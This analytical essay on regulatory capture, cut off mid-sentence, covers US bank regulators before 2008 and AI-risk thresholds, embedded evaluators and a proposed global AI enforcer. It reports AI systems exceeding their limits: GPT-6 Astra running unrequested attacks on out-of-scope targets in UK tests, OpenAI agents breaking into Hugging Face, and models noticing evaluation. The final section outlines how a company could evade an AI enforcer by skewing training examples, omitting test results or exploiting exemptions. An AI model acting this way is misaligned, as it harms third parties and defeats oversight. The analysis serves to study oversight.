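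The OCC went further in 2003 and proposed two rules that would exempt national banks from many more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters. Kwak reports, from a government audit, that the vast majority of the individually written letters opposed the rules. Opponents were a majority in every category of respondent except one banking industry category. The OCC changed some details but refused to compromise on the main point.

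Two of the theories don't fit this episode well. In Stigler's account, the losers are too scattered to notice a rule or fight it, but here they included state governments with their own lawyers. In Wagner's account, an agency gives way because companies overwhelm it with paperwork and their opponents drop out, but here the opponents wrote most of the letters that weren't form letters. The number of letters doesn't measure public opinion, and state officials were defending their own powers as well as their residents. Still, the OCC had heard from both sides, so hearing only from the banks can't be why it adopted the rules.

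The OCC's finances provide a better explanation. National banks pay it fees, and a bank can choose a state charter instead, which would put it under different regulators. Freedom from state law is a reason to choose the national charter. John Hawke, who headed the OCC, told The Wall Street Journal in 2002 that he was "not the least bit ashamed" to promote this advantage. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved their main American banks to national charters in 2004, the year the rules became final. JPMorgan was also merging with a bank that already had one, so the rules may not have been its reason.

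A change of party can't explain the OCC's whole campaign to override state law. Carpenter and Moss describe such overrides as a favourite deregulatory method of George W. Bush's administration, but the OCC issued the late-fee regulation while Bill Clinton was president, and Clinton had appointed Hawke. The OCC's staff may have sincerely believed that one national market needed one set of rules. Since acting on that belief also brought the agency fees, the decisions alone can't show whether the belief or the fees mattered more.

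### Mortgage lenders that the Federal Reserve did not examine

In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act to protect people who took out certain expensive mortgages. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules. It also supervised companies that owned banks. Many of these companies also owned mortgage lenders that were not banks, but the Fed chose not to examine those lenders for compliance with consumer protection law.

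Kwak thinks this decision seems to contradict the intent of the 1994 Act, because the Act applies to mortgages with certain terms, whatever kind of institution made them. This is a stronger case than Smiley's. The Fed had a partial defence, because the Federal Trade Commission was responsible for enforcing consumer law against lenders that were not banks. But the commission did not routinely examine those lenders, so the Fed's decision meant that no agency did.

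A decision not to inspect is also much easier to miss than a new rule. Law professor Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, argues that American rule-making is fairly well protected against capture because agencies must publish their proposals and hear objections. But agencies can usually decline to enforce a rule without giving notice, and courts have long refused to review such decisions. He suggests researchers may have been looking for capture in the wrong place. The OCC's opponents could write letters about a published proposal, but homeowners had no similar chance to object when examinations didn't take place.

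An exchange of support for favours is a poor explanation of the Fed's choice. The Fed funds itself, mostly from interest on the securities it holds, so it did not need fees from mortgage lenders. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, was also popular enough with the public that he could have risked annoying a few lenders. According to *Incentives and Ideology* (Kwak, 2014), more Americans viewed him favourably than unfavourably between 1997 and 2006, by margins of 13 to 44 percentage points.

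Greenspan opposed such regulation on principle. He said in 2003 that private regulation was generally far better than government regulation at restraining excessive risk. He had held similar views long before he joined the Fed, so he did not absorb them from the bankers he supervised there. In 1963 he argued in a newsletter edited by the novelist Ayn Rand that companies' need for a good reputation protected consumers better than regulators could. In October 2008 he told Congress that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest, himself included, were in "shocked disbelief".

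Greenspan had also heard the opposite view. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, privately urged him around 2000 to send examiners into these lenders, but Greenspan disagreed. He later explained that there were too many small lenders to police and that dishonest ones might advertise the Fed's supervision as a seal of approval. These reasons may have been bad, but they show that he had considered the alternative.

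Banks could still have had an indirect influence, by supporting the appointment of people like Greenspan and promoting the ideas that made his views respectable. *Incentives and Ideology* argues that the industry uses sponsored research, publicity and lobbying to turn ideas into political weapons. Its example is a report in which a bankers' organisation claimed that new rules would make the American economy almost 3 per cent smaller. The report appeared after the crisis, so it can't explain what officials believed beforehand.

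Engstrom objects that this kind of capture begins to resemble an ordinary contest of ideas. Carpenter and Moss would also want proof that companies had deliberately spread the belief. Greenspan had published his conviction by 1963, so it is unlikely to meet that test.

The Fed knew little about what these lenders were doing, but it had examiners and had decided not to send them. Its position therefore also differed from that of McCarty's agency, which accepts the industry's answer because it has no way to check it.

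### A regulator that competed for customers

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated thrifts, which are savings institutions that mainly make home loans. Like the OCC, it was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and those firms could switch to another regulator. Kwak calls it "perhaps the worst offender" because it seemed to attract firms by promising lax regulation. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, gave up its national bank charter and moved to the OTS.

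The agency's largest customer was Washington Mutual, which in 2008 became the biggest bank failure in American history. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that the bank supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. Over five years the agency's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, but the agency's leaders did little to force it to correct them. The examiners evidently had the facts, so a lack of information can't explain the agency's weakness.

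The OTS's treatment of IndyMac, another thrift, is even harder to excuse. In May 2008 IndyMac's parent company gave it $18 million of new capital, and the OTS let it count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. This made the thrift look better capitalised than it had been and spared it extra restrictions from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits. IndyMac failed in July.

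A sincere belief in free markets can't explain this. Investors can discipline a bank only if its figures are accurate, so an official who trusted markets would have had more reason to insist on the right date. A better defence is that OTS officials wanted to avoid frightening depositors into a run. They might have meant to protect the public, but they misled the insurer that would have to pay if they were wrong.

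Congress created competition between regulators by letting banks choose among them, which means a bank can withhold its fees from one agency by moving to another. Competition can therefore be a means of capture as well as an alternative explanation for weak supervision. If an agency relaxes its supervision to keep a large bank's fees, it is making the kind of exchange that Stigler described, with fees in place of votes. The bank doesn't have to ask for anything, because the agency can see what happens to other agencies when banks leave them. Carpenter and Moss count a bank's choice of the least rigorous regulator among the ways companies can weaken regulation.

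To meet their standard, anyone alleging capture would still need to know why a particular bank switched to a thrift charter, because the charter had other attractions, including freedom from many state laws. The most useful evidence would be a record showing that a bank threatened to leave its regulator over a specific decision and that the regulator then changed the decision.

### Supervisors at the New York Fed

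The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the country's largest banking companies. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the crisis. Some of the supervisors Beim interviewed for his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* said that they and their colleagues had deferred too much to the banks. One said that capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

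Beim also found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the organisation wanted everyone to agree before it acted. He recommended hiring more outspoken people and encouraging them to disagree. He thought a general faith that markets would correct themselves had made supervisors reluctant to tell banks what to do.

These interviews are valuable because they describe how supervisors behaved, whereas most evidence about the period concerns what agencies decided. The interviewees had little to gain by criticising their own work. Their accounts fit one of the three routes to capture that Kwak proposed, in which officials come to share a bank's outlook through daily contact. But the interviewees were looking back after a disaster, when everyone wanted an explanation, and Beim had no comparable interviews from an agency that had done well.

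Fear of a superior also differs from sympathy with a bank. Suppose a supervisor notices that a bank is relying too heavily on overnight loans, but stays silent because the boss dislikes surprises. The bank benefits, but it did nothing to cause the silence, and the same supervisor would probably have stayed silent about a problem at a hospital. Three weeks is also a short time to absorb bankers' view of the world. A newcomer might be more likely to pick up colleagues' habits, whatever originally caused them.

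The banks did have some formal power over the New York Fed. They elected six of its nine directors, three of whom were usually bankers, and the directors chose its president with the Federal Reserve Board's approval. The directors had no say in supervising individual banks, but a president who owed the job partly to bankers might still have been slow to encourage supervisors to confront banks. The Dodd-Frank Act later took the vote on the president away from the directors who represented banks.

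### Buiter and Blinder on the response to the crisis

A similar dispute took place in public in August 2008, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Over the previous year the Fed had cut its main interest rate from 5.25 to 2 per cent and lent 29 billion dollars to help JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Buiter attacked this record in a paper that was 141 pages long, according to Macroblog's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008).

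Buiter thought the Fed had cut rates too far, given that inflation was rising, and had rescued financial firms on terms that would encourage them to take more risks. He blamed this partly on cognitive capture and did not accuse anyone of taking bribes. His other explanations included mistakes in the Fed's economic reasoning and its fear that politicians would reduce its independence.

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Fed, replied that the Fed had been right to intervene, and made his case by retelling the story of the Dutch boy and the dike. In his version, the boy finds a leak but remembers a school lesson about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks if they expect a rescue. He decides that careless builders don't deserve help and that people were foolish to live on a flood plain. He walks on, the dike bursts and everyone drowns, including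 the boy.

This reply is more about the public interest than the Fed's state of mind. If a bank's collapse would ruin many other people, a central bank that rescues it may be serving the public, even if it sympathises with bankers. Later events supported Blinder on interest rates. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed three weeks after the conference, and economists later dated the start of the recession to December 2007. By the end of 2008, few people thought the Fed had done too much to support the economy.

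Buiter's complaint about the terms of the rescues is stronger. The Fed could have been right to lend but wrong about how much to charge or what collateral to accept, and bankers had an obvious interest in those terms. To show that their outlook influenced the Fed, we would want to know whether it gave equal weight to similar warnings from people outside finance. Neither man's argument settles that, and it is hard to test during a panic because banks are among the first to know that other banks are in trouble.

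### Lobbying and mortgages

From 1999 to 2008 the financial sector reported spending $2.7 billion on lobbying the federal government, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. People and political committees connected with the sector also gave more than $1 billion to campaigns. These figures don't show what the industry got in return.

*A Fistful of Dollars* (2009), by the International Monetary Fund economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, matched lenders' lobbying records to the loans that each lender made from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to their borrowers' incomes. A household that earns 60,000 dollars and borrows 180,000 has a loan-to-income ratio of 3, while one that borrows 240,000 on the same income has a ratio of 4 and is much less able to keep up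 its payments after a setback. These lenders also expanded their lending faster, and the share of loans that they sold to investors rose faster.

In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where the lenders that lobbied had grown faster. These lenders' shares did unusually badly around the rescue of Bear Stearns and the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and unusually well when the government announced its bailout. They were also more likely to receive bailout money.

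The lenders that lobbied took more risk than their competitors. Loose rules can't by themselves explain this difference, even if lobbying kept the rules loose and that led to bad loans, because the same rules applied to lenders that didn't lobby. Lobbying might instead have secured lighter enforcement for particular lenders, or given them confidence that the government would rescue them. Riskier lenders may also have lobbied more because new rules would have cost them more. The lenders' share prices don't show which explanation is right, since the riskiest lenders would gain most from a bailout whether or not they had influenced it.

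The study supports one part of the economic theory, that companies with the most at stake try hardest to influence policy. But it measures loans rather than agencies' decisions, so it can't show that the lobbying changed any regulator's decision.

### Telling the explanations apart

The table lists the evidence that would help most in each case.

| Decision | Best-supported form of influence | Rival that fits about as well | Evidence that would separate them |
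|---|---|---|---|
| The OCC overrides state laws | Fees from banks that could choose another regulator | Sincere belief in uniform national rules | Internal estimates of the fees the OCC expected to gain |
| The Fed doesn't examine some mortgage lenders | Shared outlook | Greenspan's older convictions, and a division of work with another agency | Records of what changed other officials' minds |
| The OTS tolerates weak thrifts | Fees, especially from its largest firms | Fear of causing a run | Comparison of how it treated large and small thrifts in similar trouble |
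| The New York Fed defers to large banks | Daily contact | Fear of superiors | Interviews or transfers that compare staff with the same bosses but different contact with banks |

The OCC and OTS needed fees and the Fed did not, but all three were lenient, so regulators can be lenient without depending on fees. However, the most blatant favour, the backdated capital at IndyMac, came from an agency that competed hard for customers. This is only one case, but it is consistent with Stigler's theory.

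Britain had no such competition at home, because a single body, the Financial Services Authority, supervised its banks, but it also supervised them lightly. Its later chairman, Adair Turner, used the term "cognitive capture" for regulators' tendency to solve problems together with a bank when they should be enforcing the rules. The authority also faced political pressure. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable companies saw it as a serious obstacle to efficient business. In the title of his chapter in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, Clive Briault, a former British regulator, asks whether the failure was capture, political dominance or collective intellectual failure, and it could easily have been all three.

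In the United States, political direction is an especially strong rival explanation to capture. A regulator can be lenient because voters elected a government that wanted leniency. In 1999 Congress let commercial and investment banks combine, by 90 votes to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House, and Clinton signed the law. If democratic majorities define the public interest, regulators who favoured large, lightly supervised banks were roughly doing what they had been told. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite a study of American mine safety which found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond the industry's own influence.

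Politicians can pass an industry's wishes on to regulators. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that regulated futures trading, proposed to consider regulating derivatives that banks traded privately. *Incentives and Ideology* repeats a colleague's account of a call she received from Larry Summers, then the deputy treasury secretary. Summers reportedly told her that he had thirteen bankers in his office who said her plan would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. The account relies on one person's memory of someone else's telephone call, but if it is accurate, the bankers influenced a regulator through her political superiors. An investigator who looked only for contact between the banks and her agency would have missed that influence.

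There is little evidence that jobs in the industry influenced regulators' decisions. Many officials later worked or lobbied for banks, but none of the decisions described here has a known link to a particular official's next employer. Regulators' dependence on banks for information also explains less than one might expect, except where banks supplied their own risk estimates, because the OTS already knew about Washington Mutual's problems and the Fed chose not to seek information.

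That leaves fees as the best-supported material influence and shared outlook as a plausible one. Shared outlook is hard to test because an official who absorbed a belief from bankers makes the same decisions as one who learned it at university or was appointed for holding it. Greenspan left an unusually clear record of his views from before he became a regulator. Most officials leave no such record, so researchers may never learn where their beliefs came from.

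## Industry influence on today's definitions of AI danger

Most of the definitions of danger in use for the most capable AI systems come from the companies that build them. California's 2025 law on such systems requires large developers to publish how they decide that a model is dangerous, but lets them choose the thresholds. A developer that defines the hazard itself does not need to capture another body that does. This differs from American banking before 2008, when the agencies that were lenient with banks at least had legal power over them.

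### Two companies' thresholds

OpenAI sets its danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing a more restricted version two days later.

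A company that only wanted to hide danger would not have applied this label. But the label also benefits OpenAI by advertising the model to governments and security firms that want its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI itself decided what the label required, so it could announce its highest danger level and begin releasing the model in the same week.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Both statements can be true if Mythos 5 doesn't help enough with novel weapons to reach that level. But someone has to decide how much help is enough, and Anthropic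 wrote the threshold, oversaw the testing and announced the result.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, checks some of this work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is reviewing the chapter on these weapons in the next report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

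The German banks that estimated their own borrowers' risk had less freedom than AI developers have. The banks could shade their estimates, but regulators had fixed the formula that turned an estimate into a capital requirement. An AI developer measures the danger of its own models and can also change the rules for how it must respond. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on, but Anthropic judged that argument itself and benefited from the change.

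Public institutes provide a partial check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute applied a different idea of danger from OpenAI's Critical level, which depends on what a model is able to do rather than what it does without being told to.

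The institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to run this test. It had no power to set the threshold or stop the release, and its results came out more than three weeks after the release began.

### From company policy to public rules

A company's definition of danger can become the starting point for everyone else's. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, some of whom worried that voluntary schemes such as Anthropic's were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to copy what they already do. They would then have little to change, while their competitors would have to catch up.

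Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to influence definitions in the European Union's AI Act directly, by raising the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced and by widening an exemption for open-source models. A later code of practice spells out what the Act requires of general-purpose models. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, cite an account of how the code, which companies helped to draft, became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

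Companies have sought changes to the list of dangers, the computing-power threshold and the exemptions, but this is not yet evidence of capture. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, so a higher threshold might only exempt harmless models. Showing capture would require a defensible account of where the threshold should have been, and evidence that pressure from companies moved it away from there.

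### What experts have noticed

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society. They counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence as important in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some harms and away from others, or present regulation as a way to lose a race with China |
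| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Influence on academics | 10 | University researchers depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and want to be close to famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies pay for articles and co-host events |
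| Donations and gifts | 4 | Investors promise money to candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies comment on a government risk framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies may be delaying the work of standards bodies |

Nobody reported private threats, and nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance, though hardly any regulators were enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in early 2024.

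Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many were concerned about the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that capture has already happened. They note that some of the loudest accusations come from companies and investors with something to gain, which fits Yackee's finding that groups tend to see capture where they have lost.

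The counts show which channels experts thought important, but they are weak evidence of how well each one works. The interviewers showed people a table of possible channels, which probably prompted some answers, and found some interviewees through their own contacts. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Some channels are also easier to see than others. For example, a staffer knows who came to dinner but may not know what a company left out of its presentation.

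Most interviewees feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought developers had little reason to do so because their products were not yet profitable. That reason is weaker now, since by October 2026 some of the same companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects the opposite danger from the one most interviewees feared. He argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to favour large established companies, which are organised enough to shape them, and that courts should mostly rely on general law. His argument rests largely on economic theory and the history of earlier technologies, so it gives a reason to watch for this kind of capture in AI but does not show that it has occurred.

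### What news reports and public comments show

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that could enable capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24 per cent of the first and 5 per cent of the second.

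Two people read each article separately. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and agreed on none in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the mechanisms are much broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The list includes breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, and a company can do either without influencing a regulator. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list can help an investigator decide what to look for, but the total of 249 can't show how common any of the mechanisms are.

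Public comments show more directly what companies tell regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by US federal agencies. They removed very short comments and mass mailings, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

Tran and colleagues found that companies' comments cited fewer sources than comments from other kinds of organisations, whereas one might expect them to cite the most if companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as comments from companies, and those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that there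 is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

This is useful evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's theory, but comparing comments of equal length leaves out the sheer volume that worried her. Tran and colleagues estimate that citations rise with length to the power of about 1.26. Since

2^1.26 ≈ 2.4

a company could match a university's citations by writing a comment twice as long. Counting citations also misses what only the company knows, such as unpublished tests of its own model. Many of the requests have not led to any regulation, so the study can't show whether the comments changed anything.

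How often organisations cited their own work depended more on the individual organisation than on whether it was a company. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 per cent of all such citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 companies. When companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The company figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues treat the difference as a lead for further work.

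### Jobs and political money

People move easily between AI companies and the public bodies that study them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK institute. Paul Christiano led safety research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the UK institute's American counterpart. These bodies need people like them because few others have worked on the most advanced models. Their earlier jobs could have left them with ties to the companies, but their appointments do not show that either was lenient toward any company.

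Some moves from government to industry look worse. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Wei and colleagues also report that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's private forums on AI. One interviewee expected companies to compete to hire the people who write the first AI rules, because those people will have so many connections.

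Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of the revolving door in the articles they studied, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, officials still had a stake in a company while in office. Nobody seems to have compared how such officials treat a former or future employer with how they treat other AI companies, the comparison that revealed favoritism among patent examiners.

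Companies also spend money on politics. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An interviewee said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a promise can influence even politicians who receive no money from the firm, because they know it could go to an opponent.

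The sums have grown since. Birhane and colleagues report that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped set up a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. They also count the $250 million Elon Musk gave to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk owns an AI company, but he also makes cars and rockets and has strong political opinions, so not all of that money should be counted as spending on AI policy.

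This money is more likely to affect whether a public definition exists than what the definition covers. As long as legislators leave the thresholds to companies, nobody needs to lobby officials about where to set them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Until then, outsiders had often tested only a nearly finished model shortly before release.

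Evaluators had good reasons to want more than tests of finished models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on how well the company monitors the model, which a test of the model can't reveal. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, at a stage of development that tests of a finished model would not have covered.

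In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained why it would let outsiders see unpublished safety material and report their conclusions. It said it wanted the public to be able to hold it to account, but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or was commercially sensitive. It began with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, except to customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of Anthropic's models.

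METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes people familiar with the earlier talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

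An early test came in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Because METR was allowed to disclose the removals, readers at least know that evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, which is better than trusting Anthropic's, provided METR is independent.

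OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can report a refusal to confirm. This rule could keep rumours out of a report, but a company might well refuse to confirm the kind of fact that mattered at Boeing, where some of the most important evidence was something employees knew and had not told the regulator.

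Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would limit what evaluators could learn, even with full access to the files.

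### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. American banks could choose their regulator too, and the Office of Thrift Supervision seems to have attracted them by promising to be lenient. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a similar reason to be agreeable, although one with a reputation for leniency would be less useful to a company that wants to reassure the public.

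Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies vary. METR has acknowledged in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that AI companies had given it non-public access and free computing power for research. Anthropic has a closer relationship with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. These evaluators compete with Accenture for the role and would benefit from such a rule, but it is also common for financial auditors.

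An AI company may try to buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but most officials who hope for a job in industry could never expect an offer that large.

Independent funding would help with these problems, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of material to review. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with an employee's access. Wagner described the same problem in a different setting. Six people could still do useful work on a narrow question if they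 chose it themselves, rather than the company. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities, but only within one large training run that OpenAI selected.

Even a well-funded evaluator may have little say over what counts as dangerous. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute developers' safety claims. This would make false claims harder to sustain, but developers would still decide which claims to make. If Anthropic set the CB-2 threshold too high, an evaluator could correctly confirm that a dangerous model was below it. Evaluators who can publish their own criteria, as Anthropic says its established partners can, are better placed to point out that a threshold is too high.

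### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its plan to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic had in mind that those examiners could see problems early. But working in the same building can also lead a regulator's staff to identify with the bank, as seems to have happened to the employee who told a bank executive "I'm one of you." METR's staff have office space at Anthropic and could come to identify with the company in the same way.

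## Which mechanisms would act on the threat definer of a global AI enforcer

Nobody has built a global AI enforcer, so there is no record of anyone capturing its threat definer. How that might happen must be inferred from existing regulators, proposals for worldwide control, and experiments on how language models make judgements. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Bostrom say little about who would write the definitions or change them later, but a draft treaty from 2025 is much more specific.

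### A treaty with a threat definer

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more intelligent than people. MIRI published Yudkowsky's Sysop proposal under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. Governments, rather than an AI, would enforce the treaty, using inspectors, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. But the treaty sets out who would decide what counts as dangerous, and a global AI enforcer would also need someone to decide that.

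The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't measure that, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. The treaty therefore limits computing power instead. Developers may not use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a new model, and need approval for anything above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. The treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

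A technical body proposes changes to the limits, keeps a list of permitted training methods, decides which research to prohibit and grants exemptions. An executive council supervises it. The council's only members at first are the United States and China, and either can veto its decisions. The council appoints the technical body's head to a four-year term, renewable once, and its members pay the budget. In an emergency the head can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

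### One limit and one exemption

An AI enforcer could get its definition of a threat from its designers' specification and training, a human council's later amendments, the evidence people supply, exemptions, or its own interpretation. A company might use each of these. Suppose an enforcer applies the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations but exempts medical models, and a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^24 operations.

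The company could start with the designers. Outsiders might notice if it asked them for a higher limit, so it would probably do better to influence the examples from which the enforcer learns what a medical model is. If those examples included a few general-purpose models that hospitals happened to use, the enforcer might learn a broad exemption that nobody had written down.

After the launch, the company could ask the council to raise the limit, but it may only need to stop the council from lowering it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve in a year's time what takes 3 × 10^24 now. The treaty bans the research behind these gains, so suppose the factor falls to 1.5. The company would then have to wait

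log 3 / log 1.5 ≈ 2.7 years

Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty resists pressure to weaken it because every council member must agree to changes. This protects against open attempts to raise the limit on computing. But a fixed limit becomes looser as methods improve, and one friendly government could veto every reduction.

The company could also influence the evidence. An enforcer that watched the chips could count operations itself but might still rely on the company's tests to judge whether a larger model would be dangerous. The company could report that a similar model was bad at designing weapons and leave out that it was good at breaking into computers.

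An exemption might be easier to get than a higher limit. The treaty lets the technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and anything else its head considers safe, even if they exceed the main limit. The company could add a large collection of patient records to its training data and call the result a medical model. Unlike a higher limit, which would also help its competitors, this exemption might help only the company.

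Even if no human helped the company, the enforcer would have to decide whether a general-purpose model trained partly on patient records was medical. The enforcer's designers can't settle every such case in advance, so its judgement would become part of the definition.

The company needs to succeed only once. If it had a 10 per cent chance at each of the five points, and the chances were independent, its overall chance would be

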